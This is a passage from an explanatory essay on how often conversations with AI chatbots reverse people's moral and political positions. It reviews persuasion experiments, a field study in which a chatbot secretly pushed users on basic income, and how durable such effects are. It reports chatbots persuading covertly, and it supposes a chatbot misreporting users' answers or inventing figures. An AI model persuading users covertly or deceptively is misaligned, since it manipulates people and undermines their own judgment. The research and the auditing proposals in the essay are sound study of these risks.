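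Neither figure is close to the midpoint, but individual answers vary around the expected score, and some fall on the other side of the midpoint. The table shows how often this would happen if scores followed a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25.

| First score | Chance of crossing the midpoint, reliability 0.94 | Chance of crossing the midpoint, reliability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
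| 5 | Almost none | 4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 16% |
| 45 | 29% | 42% |

A study without a control group could thus find that around 40% of mild opponents reversed their position after a message that had no effect. Firm opponents switch sides much less often, but their 4% rate still matters if an AI system reverses only a few of them in every hundred.

The expected retest score also depends on the group's mean. If most people favour the policy and the mean is 65, the expected retest score for someone who first scored 5 rises from 18.5 to 23. Opponents of a popular policy will therefore seem to soften more than opponents of an unpopular one, even if both groups are equally firm.

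Asking the baseline question twice removes much of the problem. When researchers average the two scores, the multiplier in the formula rises from r to 2r ÷ (1 + r), or from 0.7 to 0.82. Someone who scored 5 both times then has an expected third score of about 13, and the chance of crossing the midpoint falls from 4% to about 1%. If a reversal must also reach 60, the chance is about 0.2%. That chance rises to about 3% for someone who scored 24 both times, just within the cut-off of 25 for a firm position.

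Real answers don't follow a bell curve, especially on moral questions, where many people choose the ends of the scale. Researchers can therefore use the calculation to plan a study, but they still need a control group.

### Choice blindness

People sometimes defend the opposite of an answer they have just given, without noticing, which psychologists call choice blindness. In 2012, the Swedish researchers Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a rigged paper questionnaire about moral principles or current moral controversies. When people turned the page, a strip with some of the statements came away and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed with a statement now appeared to have agreed with its reverse.

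The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the position they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

Some of them may have noticed and kept quiet out of politeness. But politeness would not easily explain a 2018 result from Strandberg and other colleagues, who secretly altered some of people's answers on political issues. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations, and a week later their own answers had shifted toward the false ones. The shift was considerably larger among those asked to give reasons for the altered answers. The team found the same pattern in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. In the second, people who were more involved in politics were no better at spotting the alterations.

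A person can give a clear answer to a serious moral question, and argue for it fluently, without holding a firm position. An evaluation that judged firmness by how well people defended their views would easily count weakly held views as firm. A chatbot might also shift some users' views just by misreporting their earlier answers and asking them to explain the misreported version.

Choice blindness doesn't belong in the base rate, though, because the researchers deceived their participants. It gives some support to the idea behind the warning sign, since it shows that deception can move people toward the opposite of their stated position. The same trick might not work on a position that someone had held and defended for decades.

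### Commitments people live by

A survey answer may be a poor measure of a real commitment. A nurse who has opposed assisted dying for twenty years is unlikely to forget her position, but she could still move a survey slider carelessly. Kiley and Vaisey found that combining several related questions into one scale made answers more consistent, while their estimates of lasting change stayed much the same. Some of the instability in panel surveys therefore comes from the questions rather than the respondents.

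Kiley and Vaisey also found that changes in social behaviour, such as churchgoing, were more likely to last than changes in private attitudes. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, which gives them a reason to keep going. Similar ties can sustain an existing commitment. The nurse's letters and arguments make her position public, so she would have to explain herself if she dropped it. Dropping it would be better evidence of a real change of mind than a different answer to a survey question.

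People usually seem to give up such commitments slowly. Among Americans who had left their childhood religion, 38% told Alper and colleagues that gradually drifting away was an extremely or very important reason. PsyPost's *Contrary to popular belief, party identification remained remarkably stable amid Trump's rise* describes a similar pattern in research on three panels covering 2011 to 2020, where party identity rarely changed abruptly, although small changes could add up over decades. If the nurse came to support assisted dying over several years, the change would need no unusual explanation, but it would be much stranger if it took fifteen minutes.

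The base rate therefore has to cover the same length of time as the reversals being judged. If 1% of people change their minds for good on some question over two years, and these changes are spread evenly, only about one person in seven million will do so in any given 15 minutes. In a short experiment, almost all the reversals in an untreated control group will come from unreliable answers. A company that follows its users for two years also has to allow for genuine changes. For party allegiance, unreliable answers and genuine changes together came to 9%.

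## How often does a conversation with AI reverse a position?

When researchers pay people to talk with an AI system that argues against their view of a policy, almost half of participants can reverse their position. People seem to give up firm positions less readily, though some abandon a conspiracy theory after talking for less than ten minutes. Such reversals are probably much rarer outside the laboratory, because few people have long arguments with a chatbot about politics.

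### AI systems against human persuaders

The 48% reversal rate mentioned earlier comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Three were about UK policy. Participants answered three questions about a policy, each on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation, and the researchers averaged the answers. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral subject, and the researchers counted only movement beyond that group's as a persuasive effect.

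The human persuaders were unusually good. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a three-week tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the policies, and paid them to prepare. Later, 43 of these debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could use it to argue with the AI that had beaten them and to see what that AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. The canvassers, from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

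| Persuader | Number | Average shift beyond the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | 6 models | About 13 points |

No layperson or debater had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. The largest among them was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. AI outperformed humans on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

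For an average shift of 13 points to reverse 48% of opponents, either many opponents must have started near the middle or some must have moved much further than 13 points. If AI had moved everyone by exactly 13 points, only opponents who started above 37 would have crossed the midpoint. The average also includes people who agreed with the policy from the start and had less room to move.

Some of the 48% would have crossed the midpoint without any persuasion. Comparing AI with human persuaders largely removes this problem, since the researchers assigned participants at random. Human persuaders reversed 24 to 34% of opponents, so talking with AI instead of a person led to roughly 14 to 24 more reversals per 100 opponents.

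### Why the AI systems persuaded more people

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI systems' lead over the debaters to the volume of information they supplied. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in 95 seconds. Limiting the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed erased its lead. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points on each scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell only about half as much. The limits seem to have mainly made the AI less informative.

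The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive 13 groups of human and AI persuaders were. The figure fell to 75% when the researchers counted only accurate claims, which suggests that inaccurate claims also contributed to persuasion. Among persuaders who made similar numbers of claims, AI had no significant advantage over humans.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, when they tested 19 language models on more than 42,000 people in the UK. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) puts the average shift at around 10 points. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that the arguments with the most information were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate.

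This explanation does not fit all the evidence. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims per conversation, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. Even with coaching, they made only four or five claims per conversation, while the slowed AI made about 12 and was only as persuasive as they were. Limiting the AI also changed several things at once, and long, rapid messages may be persuasive partly because they leave people little time to think of objections.

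The experiments also don't show why extra claims help persuade people. Each claim might add some weight, as a good reason should. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. Someone who does that is hardly reasoning about the policy, so a high reversal rate would be more worrying if this were the main cause.

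### Do firm opponents change sides as often as mild ones?

The 48% includes both mild and firm opponents, and the evidence on how they differed is only indirect. AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially agreed less with the policy (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of agreement, 3.7 at the 75th). This doesn't show that AI had a large effect on firm opponents, because people with low agreement may not hold their position firmly, and the lead measures AI's effect relative to human persuaders rather than its total effect. The lead was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), possibly because their knowledge helped them resist.

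Believers in conspiracy theories offer a harder test, because many psychologists had regarded them as nearly immune to counterevidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and participants rated the summary from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned them to a conversation in which the model argued against the theory and responded to their reasons, or to one about a neutral topic. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average.

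In the first of the two main experiments, 27.4% of the believers who heard the counterarguments fell below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The conversation therefore reversed about 25 in every 100 believers. The odds ratio is about 15, but it isn't comparable with the ratios in Google DeepMind's evaluation, where the comparison group also read persuasive material. Average belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and 12.3 points more in the second experiment.

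Anyone who scored above 50 could take part, so some believers were barely convinced at the start. Participants also rated how important the theory was to their understanding of the world, and the conversation reduced belief less among those who rated it more important. Among people who gave the highest rating, belief still fell 5.8 points more than in the control group, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). An average change of that size would turn few firm believers into disbelievers, unless a handful of them changed their belief by a very large amount.

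The effect followed a U-shaped curve as initial confidence in the theory rose, instead of shrinking steadily. People who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more. That might be sensible if they had learned from experience that AI tends to be right. But some of them may have just deferred to the model, which is closer to undue influence.

The exact figures may change. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice of a possible problem that the editors are still looking into. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that there were inconsistencies in how the researchers had screened participants, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size,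 and *Science* began evaluating them. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks secure, but the 27.4% is best treated as approximate.

A review of nine later trials also supports the main finding, with an average reduction in conspiracy belief of 0.45 standard deviations. Some newer work is less informative about firm beliefs because it deals with theories that people have only just encountered. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) describes one such study, in which researchers used a chatbot to counter conspiracy theories before they became entrenched.

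Conspiracy theories also differ from the nurse's position because they are claims about what happened. Most are false, so a model that argues against them has plenty of good evidence to use. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI can also argue people into conspiracy theories, so evidence doesn't fully explain its persuasiveness. Still, no document or photograph could settle whether it is wrong to help a patient die, so the 25 in 100 figure is a poor guide to how often a chatbot could reverse a moral commitment.

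### Voters and their candidates

Many people are also firmly attached to a presidential candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could weaken that attachment. More than 2,000 American adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, explained it in writing, and then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of the two.

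Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points toward her, and Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump one moved a little over two points toward him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The effects were larger in repeat experiments in Canada and Poland. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the shift among Trump supporters at about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

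A four-point shift would be large for an advertisement, but it would reverse few voters' positions. If everyone moved equally, only people within four points of the midpoint would change sides. The average shift on UK policies was about three times as large. Stronger loyalties probably explain part of the difference, but the UK conversations also lasted more than twice as long and used different models.

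Persuasiveness can vary a good deal between models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with a combined sample of 19,145. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Reversal rates might well differ between models in a similar way.

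### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that a persuasive conversation took place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service with features such as web search and voice conversations, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for about four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight:

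- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people).** The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These people used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

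The chatbot had secret instructions to bring up basic income at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally, for example when someone asked about jobs or taxes.

| Result | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Average shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in votes on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

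In the last row, answers to one survey question are counted as votes in a hypothetical ballot. The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, but the plausible range for the open conversation is about 17 to 25 points.

However, these 21 points are not a reversal rate, because the researchers counted support for the payment as a vote in favour and every other answer, including a neutral one, as a vote against. Someone who moved between support and neutrality, in either direction, therefore changed their vote without reversing their position.

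People with more extreme views may have been slightly harder to move. In the open conversation, the shift was 0.078 standard deviations smaller for each point between a person's initial view and the middle of the five-point scale, so someone at either end would have moved about 0.16 standard deviations less than someone in the middle. This difference became unreliable when the researchers left out neutral participants. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because few Americans seem to have settled opinions about it, so even a person at the end of the scale was probably much less committed than the nurse.

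The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. After five weeks it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was meant to persuade. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics to talk about. This nearly doubled the share, to 60%.

Too few mentions cannot fully explain the small effect. The estimated effect on people with whom the chatbot did argue its side was still only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers also used earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to argue its side. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views shifted no more. Passing remarks about basic income apparently persuade people less than a conversation about it does. The sentences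 that named the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers secretly told the chatbot either to present social media as good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and paid people to discuss the subject. The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. The two tests covered different subjects, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but a hidden goal had far more influence when people were discussing the topic it concerned.

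### Why large effects have not appeared outside experiments

Chatbots haven't visibly transformed public opinion, even though one conversation can move people so far. One explanation is that, as Simon argues, getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Usage data support him. In the field experiment, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss abortion about once every five years. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of those conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation.

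Velez and colleagues expect the people who do bring up politics to be the most politically engaged users, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change. A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often, but users might object. In the field experiment, people found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

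Hackenburg and colleagues, whose results look far more alarming, largely agree about exposure, noting that it is hard to get people to argue by text for 14 minutes without paying them. Most of the effect they measured had faded when they asked participants again months later.

A more sceptical explanation is that laboratory effects looked larger than they were because participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues makes this less convincing, because it measured what people did with money, not just the opinions they reported. Participants could keep a £1 bonus or give some of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. People who changed their opinion on a policy still might not act on it, since earlier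 research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated.

The field experiment might also understate how influential chatbots could be. Its chatbot had written instructions but no training to make it more persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Most had known this chatbot for only a few months by the end. The effect was somewhat larger among people who trusted it beforehand (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Velez and colleagues also acknowledge that a small effect can matter if it reaches enough voters in a close election.

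Cost may affect how often people encounter persuasive AI. Simon cites an estimate that campaigns could persuade a voter with AI for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is real but limited, and campaigns would still have most of the difficulty of finding people willing to listen.

Lack of exposure seems to me the wrong reassurance for some users, however

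The nurse might bring up assisted dying herself after a friend's death and talk about it for an hour. That would give the AI the opening that the hidden persuader rarely found, and the conversation would be much more like the laboratory ones.

### From laboratory rates to ordinary use

A reversal rate from an experiment measures what a model can do once someone is discussing the subject with it. The number of reversals it causes among its users also depends on how many of them ever have such a conversation:

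reversals caused = firm opponents × share who have a persuasive conversation × (reversal rate with persuasion − reversal rate without it)

Suppose 10,000 users of a chatbot firmly oppose assisted dying, and over two years 100 of them discuss it at length with the chatbot, which argues for legalisation. If eight of those 100 reverse their position, when two would have done so anyway, the chatbot causes six reversals. If 100 of the 10,000 would have changed their minds over the same two years for ordinary reasons, the company running the chatbot would see about 106 reversals instead of 100, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

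The company would learn more by looking only at the 100 people who had the conversation, among whom it would find about eight reversals instead of two. But people who choose to discuss assisted dying with a chatbot may already have doubts, so some of the extra reversals might have happened without the conversation. A randomised experiment avoids this problem, but its reversal rate greatly overstates how often users change sides.

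Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluations also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. They note that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outside auditors could send it the same prompts over time and look for a political slant. Their data suggest that this would work better than waiting for reversals. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had no detectable effect on the imaginary ballot, but the persuasion was visible in the conversation logs. The chatbot had argued its assigned side with 44% of the people it was told to persuade and with about 1% of everyone else.

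## Do the reversals last, and what does lasting show?

When an AI system persuades people to take a new position on policy, most of the effect fades within months, although a little can remain almost a year later. Some other changes, such as losing faith in a conspiracy theory, have lasted better. Researchers measure durability by asking people again weeks or months later. This helps distinguish passing reversals from lasting ones, but it is a poor guide to whether the influence was undue, because both good arguments and uncorrected false claims can have lasting effects.

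### How much of the effect remains

Researchers usually express durability as a share of the original effect:

retention = effect at the follow-up ÷ effect immediately after the conversation

Both effects are differences from a control group.

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who in September 2026 went back to the people from their contests between AI and human persuaders. They had 2,782 people rate the same UK policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave to charity.

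Other studies followed up sooner. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) followed up one month later with people who had discussed UK politics with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed one of these theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some of them talked with a Claude model that argued against the theory.

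Two studies used AI to try to change something other than a stance. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), talking with a chatbot that played a typical Republican made Democrats feel warmer toward Republicans. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a reflective conversation with AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong.

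| Study | What AI changed | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth toward Republicans | 1 week | About 11% |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | All of it |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral judgments | 2 weeks | All of it |
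| Velez and colleagues | Views on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on UK policy | 1 month | 36 to 42% |
| Rabb and colleagues | Belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories | 5 to 6 weeks | 49% |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between Harris and Trump | More than a month | 34% |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | No significant fading |
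| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on UK policy | 10 months (median) | 14% |

Over the first two months, whether a reversal lasts seems to depend at least as much on its subject as on time. Someone who learns that their main evidence for a conspiracy theory is false may have no reason to believe it again, whereas someone persuaded to support a policy will probably hear arguments against it later. But this can't be the whole explanation, because changes in belief about antisemitic conspiracy theories faded too. The two-month result also comes from the paper that *Science* is still re-examining.

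Small doses of persuasion may fade within days. In the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hidden persuasion had an estimated effect of 0.034 standard deviations across all participants. The estimate was 0.059 for people whose chats had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the seven days before the final survey, and 0.099 for those with an opening in the last 24 hours. The researchers warn against treating these differences as causal, since participants chose what to talk about and when.

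### Two ways to calculate retention

The percentages in the table do not all measure the same thing. The obvious method is to compare the persuaded group with the control group at the follow-up. Lin and colleagues instead asked how much of each person's initial movement was still there, using this equation:

change by the follow-up = a + b × immediate change + c × starting position

The value b measures how much of the initial movement lasted, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. For candidate preference, b was 0.34. Comparing the groups gave a similar retention of 26%, but the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In the researchers' simulations, the equation detected persistence in 85% of cases, while the group comparison detected an effect at follow-up in only 41%.

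The extra precision has a drawback, because people's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the conversation. If a Trump supporter misreads the scale in the first survey and then answers correctly in the next two, the correction looks like a lasting change. Controlling for starting positions reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Rabb and colleagues used the same equation, and their data show why a control group is essential. Among people who heard the counterarguments, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and then rose to 70.3 at the follow-up. Based on that group alone, 80% of the drop had lasted, compared with 49% by the equation. The researchers attribute the gap largely to the control group, whose belief had also fallen by the follow-up although nobody had argued with them. Some regression to the mean was likely because the study included only believers.

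### Deep canvassing

The best-known evidence that one conversation can change political attitudes for months comes from deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask voters about their own experiences and listen without judgment. In 2016, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published an experiment conducted in Miami on prejudice against transgender people. In conversations of about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different. Three months later, these voters were still less prejudiced than a control group who had talked about recycling.

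In 2020, Kalla and Broockman published three larger experiments. In one, on immigration, conversations in which people exchanged personal stories reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. Otherwise identical conversations that relied on arguments alone had no effect.

AI's effect on UK policy opinions started much larger than the effect on prejudice but may have ended up about the same size. If scores had a standard deviation of about 25 points, the 1.9 points left after ten months would also be roughly 0.08 standard deviations. The comparison is loose, because effects on prejudice and policy opinions may fade at different rates.

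AI does not seem to become much more persuasive by imitating deep canvassing. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave language models one of eight sets of instructions, those told to use deep canvassing were significantly less persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible. But the researchers compared the immediate effects, and the ranking could be reversed a year later if the effects of deep canvassing last longer.

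### Does lasting change show careful thought?

A prominent theory of persuasion, the elaboration likelihood model, predicts that people keep a new opinion for longer if they thought carefully before adopting it. Richard Petty and the psychologist John Cacioppo developed the model in the 1980s. It distinguishes a central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments and connect them to what they already know, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments, without examining the arguments. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) explains that, under the model, someone who has to ask questions or defend a view in conversation should change their opinion more permanently than someone who only reads a flyer.

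Costello and colleagues take the durability of their results as a sign that participants seriously considered the AI's arguments. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, since a person might also keep a new belief because friends share it, or because they ask the same chatbot about it every week and get the same answer.

Careful thought doesn't guarantee fair persuasion either. Suppose a chatbot gives the nurse invented figures on how well safeguards work abroad. She might study them closely, connect them to her experience on the wards and reach a sensible conclusion from false premises. Her new position could last for years because she had thought about it carefully.

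The theory also implies that if AI persuades people by leaving them little time to think of objections, its effects should fade faster than those of slower human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of faster fading, since AI retained 14% of its effect and humans retained 5%.

However, ten months may be too late for a good test. Little of either effect remained by then, so the follow-up could have missed a large difference in how fast they faded, such as AI's effect collapsing in the first week and the humans' over several months. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a plausible range for the human persuaders from no effect to 1.9 points, or about a quarter of the original effect. The result counts against the idea that AI's influence is unusually shallow, but follow-ups after a few days and a few weeks would test it better.

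People may also keep an opinion after forgetting where they got it. Lin and colleagues asked participants at the follow-up what they remembered about their conversation with the AI. Those who remembered something did not retain significantly more of their change in opinion than those who remembered nothing, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference. An investigator who asked the nurse a year later why she had changed her mind might not learn that she had talked to a chatbot.

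### The sleeper effect

Influence occasionally grows with time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers a film about the Battle of Britain. Some of its effects on their opinions were larger after nine weeks than after five days. The usual explanation is that people discount a message from a source they distrust, then forget the source but remember the message. The nurse might dismiss a chatbot's argument because it came from a machine, then find it convincing months later when she no longer remembers where it came from.

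In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, and a chatbot argued for a stricter or more lenient view.

| The chatbot argued for | Before | Immediately after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgment | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgment | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

The change over the two weeks was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 47 people returned for the follow-up. It is also unclear what they would have been discounting, because they found the persuasive chatbot about as convincing as a neutral one. When the chatbot argued for stricter judgment, ratings of how severely to punish the wrongdoer rose significantly only at the follow-up, which is closer to a true sleeper effect. However, that result rests on about 26 people, and the chatbot's arguments were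 not aimed at changing their views on punishment.

None of the average ratings crossed the midpoint of five, so these lasting changes were mostly not reversals. But if sleeper effects occur with AI, some people will change sides weeks after the conversation. A follow-up that included only those who reversed the same day would miss them.

### Averages hide who changed

An average of 14% could mean that everyone kept a little of the change or that a few people kept all of it. Suppose a chatbot moves 100 opponents of a policy from 30 to 60, so that all of them reverse. Ten months later, 14% of the 30-point shift remains and the average score is 34.2. All three of these outcomes would produce that average:

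| Scores ten months later | Average | People who still support the policy |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people score 34.2 | 34.2 | 0 |
| 14 people score 60 and 86 score 30 | 34.2 | 14 |
| 24 people score 60, 66 score 30 and 10 score 0 | 34.2 | 24 |

In the last case, ten people have become more opposed than they were at the start, and they cancel out some of the lasting reversals.

The rate of fading is weak evidence that people differ in how much of the change they keep. If AI's effect on policy opinions shrank by the same proportion every month, the 40% left after one month would fall to about 0.01% after ten. In fact, 14% remained. The two follow-ups involved different models and participants, but much of the effect seems to disappear quickly and the rest slowly. This would happen if most people soon returned to their old view while a minority kept the new one, or if everyone moved back toward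 their old view quickly at first and then more slowly.

Lira Luttges and colleagues have more direct evidence that an average can hide who changed. In their final experiment, the average gain in warmth was no longer statistically significant a week after the conversation. When they added data from an earlier experiment, a small effect remained, mostly among the most extreme partisans. This was a change in feelings rather than a change of sides, but it should worry anyone who relies on averages to detect influence on firm commitments, because the people with the strongest views may be the ones in whom a change lasts.

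To count lasting reversals, researchers need each person's answers from before the conversation, immediately afterwards and at the follow-up:

share of reversals that last = people who reversed and are still on the new side ÷ people who reversed

Lin and colleagues came closest to measuring whether reversals last when they asked people how they would vote. They calculated that about 50% of the immediate change in intention to vote for Harris, and 63% of the change for Trump, remained after more than a month, compared with 34% of the change in candidate preference on the 100-point scale. But the voting figures also include people who had been undecided.

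Even individual histories can be misleading. If the nurse scores 62 after the conversation and 48 at the follow-up, she may have changed her mind again or just placed the slider differently. Asking her twice at the follow-up, as at the baseline, would help show which happened.

### People who do not return

Some participants never answer the follow-up survey, and they may differ from those who do. People who regret changing their minds might avoid a survey that reminds them of it, which would make reversals look more durable than they are. Reversals could also look less durable than they are if people who are content with their new opinion lose interest in the subject and skip the survey.

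Suppose 100 people reverse a commitment and 70 return for the follow-up, where half of them, 35 people, still hold the new position. The share of all 100 reversals that lasted could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the missing 30 people kept the new position, to 65%, if all of them did. The researchers therefore cannot tell whether most reversals lasted.

Real studies often lose about this share of their participants. About 69% of participants returned for the ten-month follow-up, and 73% returned in the study of antisemitic conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people who had talked with AI were as likely to return as those who had talked with humans. That makes the comparison between AI and humans more trustworthy, but the kinds of people who returned may still have differed between the two groups.

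One cautious approach is to assume that everyone missing went back to their original position. Under that assumption, Lin and colleagues' estimate falls from 34% to 25%. Costello and colleagues made the same assumption about the 14% who dropped out of their first experiment and still found a 12.7-point difference in conspiracy belief.

This problem is harder for a company that monitors its own chatbot. Users who decide the chatbot misled them may stop using it, so the company would mainly see those who are still happy with their new opinions. Researchers who study religious groups have a similar problem when converts leave.

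### What lasting and fading changes can mean

A lasting reversal might show that someone had good reasons to change, or that the influence became entrenched. If a reversal fades, the pressure may have worn off, or the person may have forgotten the arguments, as people ordinarily do. How quickly someone changed sides doesn't show whether the influence was undue either. The table gives an innocent and a troubling explanation for each combination of speed and duration, using the nurse's move from opposing assisted dying to supporting it.

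| Change and result | Innocent explanation | Troubling explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and lasting | She learned something important and still finds it convincing a year later | The chatbot gave her false figures that she never checked |
| Fast and fading | She was impressed at the time, then remembered her objections | The chatbot made her feel guilty, and the guilt wore off |
| Slow and lasting | She thought about the question for months and used the chatbot as one source among several | She gradually let the chatbot's judgment replace her own |
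| Slow and fading | She came round to the new view over months, then experience led her back | Her new view lasted only as long as she talked with the chatbot every night |

Durability would be useful evidence if undue reversals lasted much more or less often than fair ones. The odds calculation is the same as for reversals themselves. If 40% of both kinds last, learning that a reversal lasted doesn't change the odds that it was undue. If 60% of undue reversals and 30% of fair ones last, those odds double. The follow-ups in this section don't provide these percentages. Researchers could estimate them by randomly assigning people to an honest or a manipulative version of the same model and comparing how many reversals last in each group. Without such a test, durability should not count for or against undue influence.

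A reversal that fades can still do harm, because people can act on a new position before they lose it. If the nurse talks to a chatbot the night before a referendum on assisted dying, her new view only has to last until she votes. Whether a reversal lasts matters more when someone has time to reconsider before acting.

Most of the evidence concerns fast changes, since most experiments use a single conversation. The exception is the eight-week field experiment, whose weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of hidden persuasion was building up. But the persuasion consisted of brief remarks about basic income, so the experiment is a weak test of what might happen to someone who confides in a chatbot every night.

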